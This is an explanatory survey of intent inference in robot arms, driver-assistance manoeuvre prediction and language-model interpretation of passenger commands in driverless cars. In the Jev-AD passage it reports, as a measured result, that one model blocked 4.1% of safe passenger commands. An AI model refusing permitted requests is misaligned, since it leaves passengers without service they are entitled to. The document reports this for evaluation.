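In the cup-and-plate example the costs were given, but *inverse reinforcement learning* estimates them from behaviour. The software looks for a cost function, a rule that assigns a cost to each action or situation, under which the person's behaviour makes sense, rather than choosing a goal from a list. A driver who regularly takes a longer route along main roads may dislike narrow streets more than extra distance. However, many cost functions fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which one is right. If every cost were zero, for example, all routes would be equally good and any behaviour would fit.

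Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by using the principle of maximum entropy: among the probability distributions that match the observed behaviour, choose the one that is otherwise as even as possible. The probability of a whole route then falls exponentially with its cost:

P(route) ∝ exp(−cost of route)

This is the same noisily rational model, applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the cost. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every cost, so a driver who responds strongly to small cost differences can behave exactly like one who responds weakly to large ones.

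In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same researchers trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. It learned how drivers weigh features such as road type, number of lanes and speed limit, so it can also score streets that a driver has never used. The model can predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination from the route so far. Predicting the destination is goal inference using the learned weights. If the route so far would be a strange way to reach the airport, the model lowers the probability that the driver is going there.

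*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses maximum-entropy inference in a robot arm, but sets the user's cost function by hand. The cost of each moment is constant while the arm is far from an object and falls as it gets close, to reflect how users move quickly at first and then slow down to line up the gripper. An object can have several possible grasps, such as a ball with 16 in one example. The software calculates the cost of each grasp and combines them, giving the most weight to those with the lowest cost, so the ball can become more likely without the user aiming for a particular grasp. The calculation can run 50 times a second.

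Some earlier methods saved computing time by inferring the goal only from where the arm started and where it is now. But when the arm is assisting, part of that movement comes from the assistance, not the user. If the cup is rated the most likely goal, the system moves the arm towards it, and the arm's new position raises the cup's probability, which leads to more assistance. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating the probabilities only from the user's inputs.

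They still assume that the user pushes the joystick as if the robot weren't helping. But someone who sees the arm heading for their goal may let go of the joystick. And if the arm is drifting too far left, the user may push right to correct it, not because they want the plate.

The noisily rational model applies to more than joystick pushes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as noisily rational choices from a set of options. If the user presses the stop button while the arm is moving towards the cup, they have chosen to stop it when they could have let it continue, which is evidence that the cup is not their goal. Pulling the arm aside by hand, or preferring one of two movements the robot has demonstrated, is also a choice of this kind. The designer has to decide which options the person was choosing between. If the user pressed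 stop because a child ran up to the table, letting the arm continue was never a real option, so the stop is only weak evidence about the cup.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

A designer can list the two objects in the example but not everything someone might do in a kitchen. Two systems from 2026 generate their own lists of possible goals, one by prompting a language model and the other by looking for things to grasp.

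*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a *particle filter*, which keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and replaces some of them over time. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". The robot describes the scene in words to a language model, adds which goals the person has already completed or rejected, and requests suggested goals many times in parallel. It then groups suggestions that mean the same thing.

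The software stops going through the suggestions once it estimates at least a 95% chance that the next one would repeat an earlier one. It calculates this chance as one minus the share of suggestions so far that have come up only once. If one of 20 suggestions is unique, the estimate is 95%. The software then drops the unique suggestion and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the other 19. If 12 of them were "pick up the sponge", that goal would start at 63%.

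These starting weights show how often the language model suggests each goal, which probably depends more on what people usually do in kitchens than on what this person wants. An unusual goal therefore starts with a low weight, and the software drops it if the language model suggests it only once.

The user's push on the joystick then changes the weights. For each goal, the software compares the direction of the push with the direction the robot would move to achieve that goal. The comparison gives 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the cup is directly to the left and the plate directly to the right, subtracting these scores from 1 gives the costs of 0, 1 and 2 in the example above. The software then updates the weights in the same way as in that example.

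Fu and colleagues average the joystick input over one second and cap each goal's probability at 95%. If the user pushes the joystick away from the directions required for all the goals, the robot stops helping and the language model uses this in its next suggestions.

Twelve people tried the system on household tasks in three scenes. When the robot already had suitable skills for a task, the system succeeded more often and finished sooner than two recent alternatives. It also identified the goal more accurately than the one alternative that had to infer goals, which picks a single goal and then takes over.

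In the third scene the robot started with no skills, so users did everything by hand the first time, and the language model wrote skills based on what they had done. Everyone succeeded by the third attempt, though some of the improvement may have come from the users' own practice at the tasks. The system had similar success rates and completion times to steering the arm without help, but people spent less time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. The robot identified objects by printed markers, so the study didn't test whether mistakes in recognising objects would have made the list of goals wrong.

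GUIDER, which Kenny and colleagues tested on recordings of one operator, builds its list of possible goals from the shape of the scene, without a language model. It takes a camera image with depth measurements, ignores everything more than a metre away, and removes points within one to three centimetres of the table's surface, where labels and bumps can look like objects. It then finds the parts of the image that stand out, divides them into separate objects and keeps only the regions that the two-finger gripper could grasp.

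The list contains places to grasp but not the reasons for grasping them. GUIDER can infer that the operator is reaching for the handle of a water jug, but not whether they want to pour from the jug or move it out of the way. It also updates the list only when it analyses the scene again, so the list omits any object added to the table since the last analysis.

GUIDER took an average of 3.7 seconds to settle on the right target, not counting the initial scene analysis, during which the operator kept the arm still for ten seconds. It settled within eight seconds in 19 of the 20 grasps, and in 14 it never changed its prediction afterwards. The slowest prediction to settle, for a bag handle, took 17.7 seconds. By the time the prediction settled, the gripper's average distance from the target had fallen from 34 to 25 centimetres, so the arm's movement probably contributed to the prediction in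 most cases.

The robot gave no help during these recordings, so every movement came from the operator, which makes the inference easier to judge. It also means nobody has yet tested whether GUIDER's predictions stay accurate when the robot acts on them and the operator reacts.

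## Predicting a driver's next manoeuvre

A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 90 metres in three seconds, so driver assistance has much less time to infer intent than a slow robot arm. If a blind-spot warning sounds only when the wheels reach the lane line, the driver still has to hear it, understand it and steer back. In *Car that Knows Before You Do*, Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015) argued for predicting manoeuvres because conventional systems often alert the driver too late to avoid an accident.

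A driver-assistance system that predicts a manoeuvre can warn about a car in the blind spot before the driver starts to steer, or keep the lane-departure warning silent when the driver means to cross the line. It could also tighten the seat belts when the driver is about to brake, or ease its hold on the steering when the driver is about to take back control. Turn signals would make some of these predictions unnecessary, but fewer than half of drivers use them before changing lanes, according to a figure cited in *Looking Inside Out* (Kung, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

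Most manoeuvre predictors don't use inverse planning. They learn from recordings what drivers tend to do just before they turn or change lanes.

### From cameras to a probability

*Driver lane change intention inference for intelligent vehicles* (Xing, Lv and colleagues, 2019) divides such a system into three parts, which monitor the traffic, the driver and the car's motion. The standard benchmark for these systems has long been Brain4Cars, a set of recordings that the 2015 paper introduced. The researchers put cameras in ten drivers' own cars, asked the drivers to ignore the cameras, and recorded 1,180 miles of city and freeway driving over two months. From this they selected 274 lane changes, 131 turns and 295 random stretches of straight driving.

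*Brain4Cars* (Jain, Koppula and colleagues, 2016) describes the equipment and a later version of the software. A dashboard camera films the driver. The software tracks 68 points on the face, estimates which way the head is turned, and summarises its movement every 0.8 seconds. A second camera films the road, GPS places the car on a map, and a logger records its speed. The software reduces all the information from outside the cabin to six numbers: whether there is a lane to the left, whether there is one to the right, whether a junction or exit lies within 15 metres, and the average, highest and lowest speed over the last five seconds.

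Every 0.8 seconds, a classifier uses the last five seconds of measurements to assign a probability to each of five outcomes: a left or right lane change, a left or right turn, or driving straight. If a manoeuvre's probability passes a set threshold, the system predicts it and then makes no new prediction for five seconds or until a manoeuvre happens.

Steering data adds little this far ahead. Kung and colleagues left out the car's own motion because an earlier study had found that it correlated with the coming manoeuvre only in the last 0.55 seconds. Speed can still provide useful context, since drivers usually go slower when turning than when changing lanes.

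### What each kind of model adds

In one Brain4Cars recording of a left turn, the driver looked straight ahead five seconds before the turn, then checked the crossing traffic by looking left at three seconds and right at two. The order of these glances helps predict the manoeuvre, but their timing varies with speed and traffic. One of the simpler classifiers that Jain and colleagues tested, a support vector machine, received all five seconds as a single list of 3,840 numbers and had no built-in representation of time. Its *precision*, the share of its predicted manoeuvres that were correct, was 44%. Its *recall*, the share of actual manoeuvres that it predicted correctly, was 38%.

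A *hidden Markov model* adds the assumption that the driver moves through a sequence of states that nobody can observe, each of which makes some behaviour more likely. In some of the studies reviewed in Deng and Söffker's *A Review of HMM-based Approaches of Driving Behaviors Recognition and Prediction* (2021), the hidden states are the intentions to change left, change right or keep lane. In the 2015 Brain4Cars model, the states have no names. The software learns how likely the driver is to move from one state to another and which head movements go with each.

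The method learns a separate model for each manoeuvre and checks which best explains the last few seconds. This is Bayes' rule again, with a likelihood learned from recordings. In each model, road conditions also influence the driver's state, and each head movement depends on the one before, since heads turn smoothly. Adding these two dependencies raised precision from 68% to 77% and recall from 68% to 71%.

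In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one, so the model loses any earlier event that the present state doesn't reflect. A *recurrent network* stores more about the past in a long list of numbers that it updates at every step. The 2016 system used a type called *long short-term memory* (LSTM), which learns what to keep, add and pass on. It can therefore retain information about a glance in the mirror until a later action by the driver makes it significant.

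Jain and colleagues trained the network to predict the coming manoeuvre at every step of a clip. An error at one step counted 37% as much as an error at the next, because the early part of a clip may not yet show any sign of the manoeuvre. The network reached 84.5% precision and 77.1% recall, predicting manoeuvres 3.6 seconds ahead on average. Better face tracking raised precision to 90.5% and recall to 87.4%, with an average warning of 3.2 seconds. This was about as large an improvement as replacing the hidden Markov model had brought.

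A *transformer* compares each moment in the clip directly with every other, so it doesn't have to carry early information through a long series of memory updates. Kung and colleagues tested a transformer and a recurrent network on the 634 Brain4Cars clips still available. The transformer got 87.5% right and the recurrent network 87.2%, but the transformer's results varied about twice as much between test splits. The researchers suspect there were too few clips, since a transformer has to learn from data much of what is built into a recurrent network about the order of events.

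The choice of input mattered more. Using only the driver's head and eyes, the recurrent network got 66% right, and adding information about the road raised that to 87%. In an earlier system, adding raw road video had lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%. Kung and colleagues instead gave their networks the positions of nearby objects and the layout of the lanes. However, the lane layout came from the dataset's annotations, while a car on the road would have to work it out and would sometimes get it wrong.

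### How far ahead the scores hold

*CaTFormer* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) came close to a perfect score on the same benchmark. The transformer links events in the cabin to events on the road one video frame earlier, and vice versa. To isolate the road's influence, it repeats part of the calculation with an average road scene and subtracts the result. This comparison takes place inside the network and doesn't show what caused the driver to act, although the researchers call it causal reasoning.

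CaTFormer had an F1-score (precision and recall combined in one number) of 98.6% on 594 clips. The best 2016 system scored 88.9%. The two papers define recall slightly differently, because predicting the wrong manoeuvre lowers it in the older paper but not in the newer one. The researchers also tested the effect of stopping the video earlier.

| Video stops before the action by | CaTFormer's F1-score | F1-score of a plain transformer |
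|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| 1 second | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 seconds | 90.1% | 85.4% |
| 3 seconds | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| 4 seconds | 63.7% | 63.2% |

The headline figure is for video that runs right up to the action, when a warning would be least useful. Four seconds before the action, CaTFormer's extra components add only half a percentage point to the score. Scores fall for earlier predictions partly because every clip starts five seconds before the action, so a prediction made four seconds ahead uses only one second of video. It is also unclear when the action starts. Kung and colleagues treat the clips as ending a second before the car crosses the lane line, which would make every warning time in the table a second longer.

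In *Driver-WM*, Chi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the traffic outside to forecast the driver's movements rather than the next manoeuvre. This also becomes harder further ahead. When Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *DriveMotion* to forecast four seconds of movement, it did no better than assuming that the driver would keep still. They point out that the original was designed for about 1.5 seconds.

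### Taking back control

In a partly automated car, the driver's next manoeuvre may be to take over control. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Driver's Hand Trajectory-Guided Takeover Intention Inference in Conditionally Automated Driving*, inferred this intention from the driver's hand movements. Their software uses camera images to locate the hands and steering wheel and to estimate depth. It then forecasts where the hands are going with a recurrent network and a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. In a driving simulator, short forecasts gave the highest accuracy and precision, while a three-second forecast better distinguished different takeover intentions.

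A hand moving towards the wheel is a good sign of a takeover because the takeover has, in a sense, already begun. The study concerned cars that ask the driver to take over, so the request also gives a rough idea of when to expect one. But with the driver-support systems now on the road, drivers mostly decide for themselves when to step in, and their hands may already be on the wheel.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, studied such takeovers in everyday driving. Their benchmark contains 162 hours from 150 drivers, with 1,793 takeovers, or about 11 an hour. It has separate tasks for detecting and anticipating a takeover. For detection, the software receives the driver's inputs, such as pressure on a pedal. For anticipation, those inputs are withheld and the data stops before the takeover begins.

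The researchers tried decision trees, recurrent networks, transformers and a large video model. The models could detect takeovers, largely from the driver's inputs. But when predicting takeovers up to five seconds ahead, every model, including those best at detection, scored about the same as a guess based only on how common takeovers are. The researchers conclude that the recordings lack the necessary information, and suggest adding eye tracking and body signals. Some takeovers may also be sudden reactions to something on the road, in which case the driver had no intention to detect a few seconds earlier.

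Switching the automation on was easier to predict than switching it off. For switching on, adding features from the video model improved the score by 42% over the best model without them.

### When manoeuvres are rare

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Suppose 2% of time windows precede a lane change, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 windows, 200 precede a lane change, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800, so only 180 of its 670 alarms (27%) are correct.

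In the Brain4Cars selection, 58% of the events are manoeuvres. With that mix, 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Precision measured on such a selection therefore shows very little about precision on the road.

Lane changes can be even rarer in real driving than in the 2% example. In the long, uncut recordings that Wang, Wei and colleagues used, a left lane change began within two seconds after only 0.4% of windows, and a right one after another 0.4%. At the combined rate of 0.8%, about 13% of the detector's alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.7% of the windows not followed by a lane change.

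The detector would also raise about 220 false flags an hour if it checked every 0.8 seconds, as Brain4Cars does, though many would fall in consecutive windows and merge into single alarms. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore report false alarms per hour, along with how much warning each correct prediction gives.

The predicted probability of a manoeuvre also depends on how common it is. The 2015 Brain4Cars model gives all five outcomes equal prior probabilities. Suppose the driver's behaviour is 20 times as probable before a left lane change as during straight driving, and these are the only two possibilities. Equal priors make the lane change 95% likely, but a prior of 0.4% makes it only 7% likely. A designer can correct this by using a realistic prior, which may also depend on the map, because a lane change is much more likely just before the driver's exit.

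Wang, Wei and colleagues also measured how much a driver's posture and movement reveal by themselves. Drivers moved their arms 3.4 times as much around the start of a manoeuvre as in steady driving on the same routes. But when software used eight seconds of movement to predict left turns, its precision, averaged over different alarm thresholds, was only about 3%, which is 2.8 times what random alarms would achieve. It did about as well relative to chance for hard braking, but the researchers couldn't distinguish its results for lane changes from chance. Drivers' movements may still contain some sign of a coming lane change, but only about 40 of the 10,000 test windows came before a lane change in each direction, too few to reveal a weak signal.

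How much these false alarms matter depends on what the car does with a prediction. In *Driver Intention Recognition*, Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 64 studies and assessed how close the technology was to being ready for use. They list its purpose, architecture and implementation among the challenges to making it reliable. A warning that is wrong three times out of four would soon annoy the driver, who might switch it off. If the car instead responded to each prediction by checking its blind spot more carefully, the same error rate would do almost no harm.

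Silencing a lane-departure warning is different again, because the detector is needed only when the car is already drifting towards the line. If half of those drifts are intended, the detector in the example would be right about 95% of the time when it classifies a drift as intended. But it would silence 5% of the warnings that drivers needed, and its error rates might be higher at such moments than in driving generally.

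Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020) address this concern in *CARPAL* with a network that forecasts the paths the driver may take and estimates how those paths affect the decision to warn or intervene. On recordings of city driving, the network missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms than the methods they compared it with.

### What the labels leave out

Most of the high scores come from clips already cut around a manoeuvre. Such clips don't test the software on a driver who spends ten minutes behind a slow lorry, repeatedly checking the mirror and deciding not to change lanes. Brain4Cars includes random samples of straight driving, but few are likely to show a driver who seems about to change lanes. Even so, the 2016 system, before its face tracking was improved, wrongly predicted a manoeuvre in about 28% of these samples. The researchers attribute most of these errors to drivers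 talking to passengers or looking at the scenery.

CaTFormer's near-perfect score also comes from data on the same ten drivers. Jain and colleagues tested their system on manoeuvres left out of its training data, but these could come from drivers who were in that data, so the results may not hold for a new driver with different habits. The two large 2026 datasets use different drivers for training and testing, so their lower scores are a better guide to how well a system would work in a new customer's car.

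A harder problem to fix is that the labels record what the driver did, not what the driver intended. Suppose a driver decides to overtake, checks the mirror, sees a motorcycle and stays in lane. A system that predicted a lane change would have identified the driver's intention correctly, but its prediction counts as an error because the recording shows straight driving. Training on such labels also teaches the system to predict what will happen rather than what the driver wants to do. This is a problem for blind-spot warnings, because the driver who needs one is the driver who wants to move over but hasn't yet seen the motorcycle. The labels can also be wrong when a driver makes a mistake, since pressing the wrong pedal is labelled as the intended action.

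Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, tried to add the missing reasons for each manoeuvre. They used 1,568 clips covering seven manoeuvres, with recordings of where the drivers were looking. Annotators chose explanations, such as a clear road ahead in the left lane, from a fixed list, and ten annotators voted on the ambiguous cases. The model predicts these explanations first and derives the manoeuvre from them, so a developer can see what a wrong prediction was based on. But the explanations are the annotators' guesses, made after they had seen what the driver did, and the drivers might have given other reasons.

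Asking drivers to report their intent as they drive, as Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy did in a simulator, would capture some abandoned manoeuvres but would also distract the drivers. Labels based on actions become even less reliable once the system is in use. If it warns a driver about the motorcycle and the driver stays in lane, the log will contain a predicted lane change that never happened, so a warning that worked will look like a false alarm.

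## Interpreting what a passenger asks for

A passenger in a driverless car mostly has to say what they want, whereas a driver's head and hand movements show that they are about to change lanes. People often don't say how the car should drive. A passenger who says "I'm late" has only described a problem, and might want the car to go faster, take another route or just show the new arrival time.

### From "I'm late" to a change in driving

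A system can get from such a remark to a change in driving in five steps:

1. Interpret the words. The passenger wants to arrive sooner.
2. Map that interpretation to one of a limited set of *driving objectives*, such as driving somewhat faster than the traffic.
3. Check whether the request is safe and lawful.
4. Plan an action or a path that serves the objective in the present traffic.
5. Execute the plan through the car's ordinary control of steering and speed.

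Sometimes the right plan is to change nothing. *Jev with Foresight*, which presented the Jev-AD system in November 2026, gives the example of a passenger in a hurry whose car is on a motorway ramp. Moving left would cause a collision, and accelerating would bring the car within 0.8 seconds of the end of the ramp, so the car keeps its lane and speed.

A language model could in principle do all five steps and steer the car itself, but it is too slow. One of the models in the Jev-AD experiments, GPT-6-luna, took 2.2 seconds per decision, and a car at 90 km/h covers 55 metres in that time. Language models are also poor at predicting what will happen next from a written list of positions and speeds. An earlier driving program based on GPT-4o-mini reasoned in text about the scene before choosing each action. It collided in 33.7% of its simulated drives, even though it only chose between actions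 such as changing lane or slowing down and left the steering to other software.

A short list of objectives is also easier to check than free text, because a program can test whether an objective such as a lane change to the left is possible now. But the list may have no entry for part of what the passenger said.

### Four questions about each command

When a passenger speaks, Jev-AD passes the command to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev reads text but doesn't write any. It gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list, which takes about 0.13 seconds. The four questions are:

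| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the command explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law? | Yes or no |
| Is it unrelated to driving? | Yes or no |
| How aggressively should the car drive? | A scale from 0 ("stop") to 4 ("as fast as possible") |
| Which manoeuvre does it request? | None, stop, change left, change right, or let a merging vehicle in |

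The system refuses a command that is at least 80% likely to be unsafe. Between 20% and 80%, it holds the command for clarification, which in the simulation meant not carrying it out. It ignores a command that is at least 50% likely to be unrelated to driving, and executes the rest. The researchers fixed these thresholds before any testing. The text of a refused command never reaches the driving step, so "Ram into the car next to us" can't influence what the car does.

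The researchers tested the questions on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev-AD refused or held all 23 unsafe ones, such as requests to tailgate or run a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. GPT-6-luna also caught every unsafe command but blocked 4.1% of the safe ones. Llama-3-8B, a smaller model, let 13% of the unsafe ones through. Because the test included only 23 unsafe commands, a system that caught them all might still miss up to about 12% of similar requests.

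The first question also covers only explicit requests. A passenger who says "get me to the station by 9:40" has not asked the car to break the law, even if it would have to speed to arrive on time. The planner must therefore enforce the speed limit, whatever the answer to that question.

The answer to the fourth question can't specify a place, so a passenger who says "stop here" beside a bus lane would have only the "stop" recorded. Jev-AD also passes the original words to the driving step, but the actions available there don't include choosing a stretch of kerb.

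### Predicting what each action would lead to

Every half second, Jev-AD chooses whether to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. For each available action, a small language model trained on traffic data predicts how the car and up to eight nearby vehicles would steer and accelerate over the next two seconds. Ordinary code turns these predictions into paths and works out whether the car would collide. It also calculates how soon the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current speeds, and labels anything under 1.5 seconds as dangerous.

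Jev then receives the passenger's request and a description in words of each action's consequences. It is instructed to choose the safe action that best fits the request. In one test on recorded traffic, the passenger asked to move left while a car was approaching in that lane at 18 metres per second. The system predicted a collision, waited 1.5 seconds and then changed lane.

The main test used 50 simulated motorway merges. The researchers ran each merge with four different commands and with no command, for each of two automated cars, which made 500 short drives. Collisions ended 26.0% of the drives when Jev chose actions from a written description of the scene, compared with 2.4% when it chose between predicted consequences.

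Most of this improvement came from spelling out the consequences, and little from the trained traffic model. A much simpler prediction, which assumed that surrounding drivers would keep their speed and heading, cut collisions to 2.8%. In replayed recordings of real traffic, the trained model cut collisions from 48.2% to 2.8%, and the simple prediction cut them to 1.8%. The trained model helped more when a passenger asked to stop. The simple version often predicted that the car behind would hit a slowing car, because it assumed the driver behind wouldn't brake. In the simulated merges, the simple version stopped in 90 of 100 cases, while the full system stopped in all 100.

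A collision rate of 2.4% would be far too high for a real road. The drives lasted at most ten seconds each, so 12 collisions in 500 drives is at least one every seven minutes, although merging is harder than most driving. Eight of the 12 involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, where every action had looked dangerous for several steps. Predicting only two seconds ahead may not be enough to keep a car from getting trapped there.

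### What the 93% measures

The researchers ran 24 scored commands in 20 scenes each and compared the results with the same drives without a command. Jev-AD did what the passenger wanted in 92.9% of these trials. In most of the failures, a request to go faster raised the speed by less than the required 2 metres per second, or a request to slow down brought the car almost to a halt.

Some of the criteria were easy to meet. For "Don't drive too fast", the car only had to avoid speeding up in response to the word "fast", so a car that ignored the sentence would probably pass. Without the seven commands of this kind, the success rate would be 91%. A request to "pull over" was also a weaker test than it sounds, because the simulated road had no shoulder and the car stopped in its lane.

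On the first ten scenes, the success rate was 90% when the command was translated into fixed answers and 65% when the driving step received only the passenger's words. Most of the gap came from indirect phrasing and commands in Chinese. With the same translation and predictions, GPT-6-luna scored 91.6%, about the same as Jev, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model.

The car also drove faster as requests became more urgent, but only up to "Drive a bit faster than usual". The three most urgent commands all produced about 26 metres per second, so a passenger who asked for the greatest possible speed went no faster than one who asked for a little more.

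Jev-AD got exact positions from the simulator instead of relying on cameras, which could miss a vehicle, and the researchers have not tested it in a real car or with passengers. Cui and colleagues published field experiments on an earlier system, Talk2Drive, in 2024. According to *Jev with Foresight*, Talk2Drive translated spoken commands into executable controls and used a memory module to adapt them to the individual.

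### Needs the passenger doesn't mention

Jev-AD responds only to what the passenger says. Intent2Drive, which Luo and colleagues presented in July 2026, also uses implicit cues, including the passenger's posture, mood, physical condition, age, occupation and attitude to risk, and the circumstances of the trip. In one of its cases, a passenger with severe motion sickness wishes aloud that the car would slow down or stop. The right response is to drive conservatively and change the destination to a safe roadside spot.

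In Intent2Drive, a single language model first writes a description of the passenger's state, such as urgency and tolerance for risk, and then uses it to select a destination and a driving objective (aggressive, standard or conservative). A developer can read the description to see why the model selected an aggressive objective, for example.

The researchers tested the model on 240 cases held out of its training. It chose the right driving objective in 85.42% of them, compared with 81.25% for a version that went straight from the cues to the objectives, a difference of about ten cases. For the destination, the figures were 81.25% and 79.17%, a difference of about five cases. The intermediate description seems to help a little, though gains this small could be partly due to chance. The best of three larger general-purpose models chose the right driving objective in 69.58% of cases, but it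 had not been trained on this dataset.

The data come from questionnaires and interviews with 226 adults, not from observed rides, so the "posture" in a case is a person's own description of themselves. A car would have to recognise posture from a camera image, and would sometimes fail. About 60% of the participants had never used a self-driving car or advanced driver assistance, and only three were 65 or older.

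The training and test cases also overlap somewhat. The researchers had GPT-4o make an altered copy of each of the 1,120 real cases, keeping the scenario but changing a few details to suit a different driving style. All the copies went into training and validation, including those made from the 240 test cases. The model had therefore seen most of the test scenarios in altered form, and it might do worse on an entirely new one.

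This overlap matters for judging which cues are useful. The researchers added the cues one group at a time and measured how often the model's destination and driving objective were right, averaging the two:

| Information given to the model | Objectives right |
|---|---|
| The passenger's words | 51.25% |
| + personal attributes | 53.96% |
| + mood and physical state | 57.50% |
| + posture, gaze and other behaviour | 58.54% |
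| + emergency events | 58.96% |
| + description of the scenario | 83.34% |

About three quarters of the gain came from the scenario, perhaps partly because the model recognised scenarios from its training. The descriptions also reveal a lot. One describes an anxious mother who urgently needs to reach a hospital because of a family accident, whereas a real taxi would have only the address she typed in. Posture, gaze and other behaviour, which a cabin camera might observe, added about one percentage point.

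### Whether a car should act on implicit cues

The case for using implicit cues is that passengers don't say everything they need. Someone who feels sick may not want to talk, and a passenger used to human drivers may expect the car to notice their needs. Luo and colleagues argue that a system that relies only on explicit requests will always have incomplete information about what the passenger wants.

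The car could easily attribute a wish to a passenger who doesn't have it, as two of the Intent2Drive cases show. The mother on her way to the hospital is holding a one-month-old baby. Another mother is going to collect a child who is waiting alone at school as it gets dark. Both lean forward, sit rigidly, watch the traffic anxiously, fidget and sigh. But the first asks for the smoothest possible ride and the second wants to arrive as fast as possible, so the right objective is conservative for the first and aggressive for the second. A car that relied only on body language would treat them alike and get one of them wrong.

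Personal attributes raise a different problem, because a passenger may not want what is typical of their group. A car might drive gently because its passenger is 70, when that passenger is late for a train. In the Intent2Drive results, personal attributes added less than three percentage points, a small gain for collecting a passenger's age, gender, occupation and health. Luo and colleagues themselves warn that wrong inferences could harm vulnerable passengers most. They also found that two people who both prefer "aggressive" driving may disagree about how closely to follow the car ahead, so even a correct label can lead to a ride that one of them dislikes.

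Speeding up by mistake is more serious than slowing down by mistake. Wrongly slowing down for a passenger who looks unwell makes the trip a little longer, but wrongly speeding up for one who looks impatient could frighten them and reduces the margin for error. A reasonable rule would therefore let the car drive more gently or ask a question in response to implicit cues, but drive faster only if the passenger asks for it in words. Nobody has yet tested such a rule, or Intent2Drive, with passengers in a moving car.

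### What people can change by voice in late 2026

Waymo lets passengers' spoken requests control much less of the car than either research system does. Riders in its new Ojai robotaxis can talk to Gemini, Google's assistant, which adjusts the cabin temperature and answers questions about the trip or the neighbourhood. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) states that riders can also request a pullover by voice, but that Gemini has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to real-time driving data. The feature is still in beta, and Waymo's older Jaguar cars don't have it, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* (2026).

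The assistant also stays inactive until the rider chooses to use it, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), so it doesn't respond to a sigh or a complaint to another passenger. After a pullover, Waymo's support staff may call to check that everything is all right, unless the ride was about to end anyway.

Before the feature's release, Jane Manchun Wong found an earlier version of the assistant's instructions in the code of Waymo's app and described it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. If a rider asked to go faster because they were going to be late, the assistant had to reply that it could not control the car's speed, and could offer to check the arrival time. The same rule covered requests to turn or to drive more aggressively.

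In that version, the assistant would not stop the car for a rider who said "stop here" either. It was supposed to explain that it couldn't, and direct the rider to the app to change the drop-off point or to the pullover button for something urgent. The released version accepts pullover requests by voice, so Waymo has since loosened this rule. The instructions did allow the assistant to interpret vague remarks about the cabin. If a rider said it was stuffy, for instance, the assistant would ask whether to adjust the temperature or the fan, where a wrong guess is harmless.

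Tesla owners can change a trip's destination by voice, which Waymo's assistant doesn't allow. Grok couldn't control anything in the vehicle when Tesla put the assistant in its cars in July 2025, Electrek reported. Since December 2025, it has been able to add and change navigation destinations, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes*.

The summer 2026 update let Grok make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. In September, The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026) reported that subscribers to its most expensive plan could also use Grok to order coffee or manage their calendars. Waymo's early instructions required its assistant to refuse all purchases. Tesla's cars also accept some indirect requests. Tesla's *Voice Commands* lists "The screen is too bright" as a command, although it describes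 a problem rather than an action.

Apart from the change of destination, none of these commands affects how the car drives. Tesla is developing voice commands that would, for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, says that owners sometimes have to switch on the turn signal early to get the system to take a different road at a junction. With voice control, they could tell it to turn left at the next stop sign, or to park away from other cars. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in June that the feature would arrive in about three months, but in July the company had not announced a release date.

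## Deciding how much to help while the goal is uncertain

A robot arm that gives the cup a probability of 88% still has to decide whether to reach for it. Suppose that helping the user towards the right object saves 4 seconds, while helping towards the wrong one costs 12, because the user has to notice the mistake and steer the arm back. If p is the probability that the arm has picked the right object, the average saving in seconds is

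4 × p − 12 × (1 − p) = 16p − 12

so helping is worthwhile only if p is above 0.75. The threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If wrong help cost only 4 seconds, the threshold would be 0.5. If the arm might knock over a full glass and wrong help cost 396 seconds, it would be 0.99.

With β = 1, one left push is enough, because it raises the cup's probability to 88% and the average saving to 2.1 seconds. With β = 0.3, the first push raises the probability to only 65%, and helping then would lose 1.7 seconds on average. A second push raises it to 77%, just over the threshold, for an average saving of 0.3 seconds. Waiting for one more push would raise the average saving to 0.8 seconds, not counting the delay, because the arm could still withhold help if the user pushed the other way.

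This calculation treats help as all or nothing. A machine can also give partial help, make a movement that suits several goals, or intervene only to prevent accidents.

### Predicting one goal and acting on it

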